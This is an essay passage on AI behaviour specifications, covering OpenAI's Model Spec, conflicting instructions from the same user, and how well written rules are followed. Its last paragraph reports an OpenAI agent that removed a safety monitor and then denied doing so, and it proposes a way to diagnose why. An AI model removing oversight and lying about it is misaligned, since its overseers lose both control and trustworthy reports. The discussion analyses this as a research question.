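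The rule gives less guidance if she says at noon, "Don't let me order cake tonight," and then asks for cake at night. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Spec's chain of command for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. This ranking does not help when both instructions come from the same user. Following the later instruction favours the pleasure account, and following the earlier one favours the health account. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the update is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases like this one.

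OpenAI has published these assumptions, so people can at least argue with them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar assumption, but in a formula that few users have heard of.

A written rule has no effect unless the model follows it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for its Claude models, that Claude may not always behave as intended. Constantin describes an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. The agent may have wrongly believed that it had permission, or it may have recognised that people would object and gone ahead anyway. To investigate, a developer could describe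 the situation to the model and ask whether removing the monitor would be acceptable. If the model says yes, it has misunderstood what people want, and better examples of their judgements might help. If it says no, it already has the information that value learning was meant to supply, and the developer has to find out why it did not act on that information.
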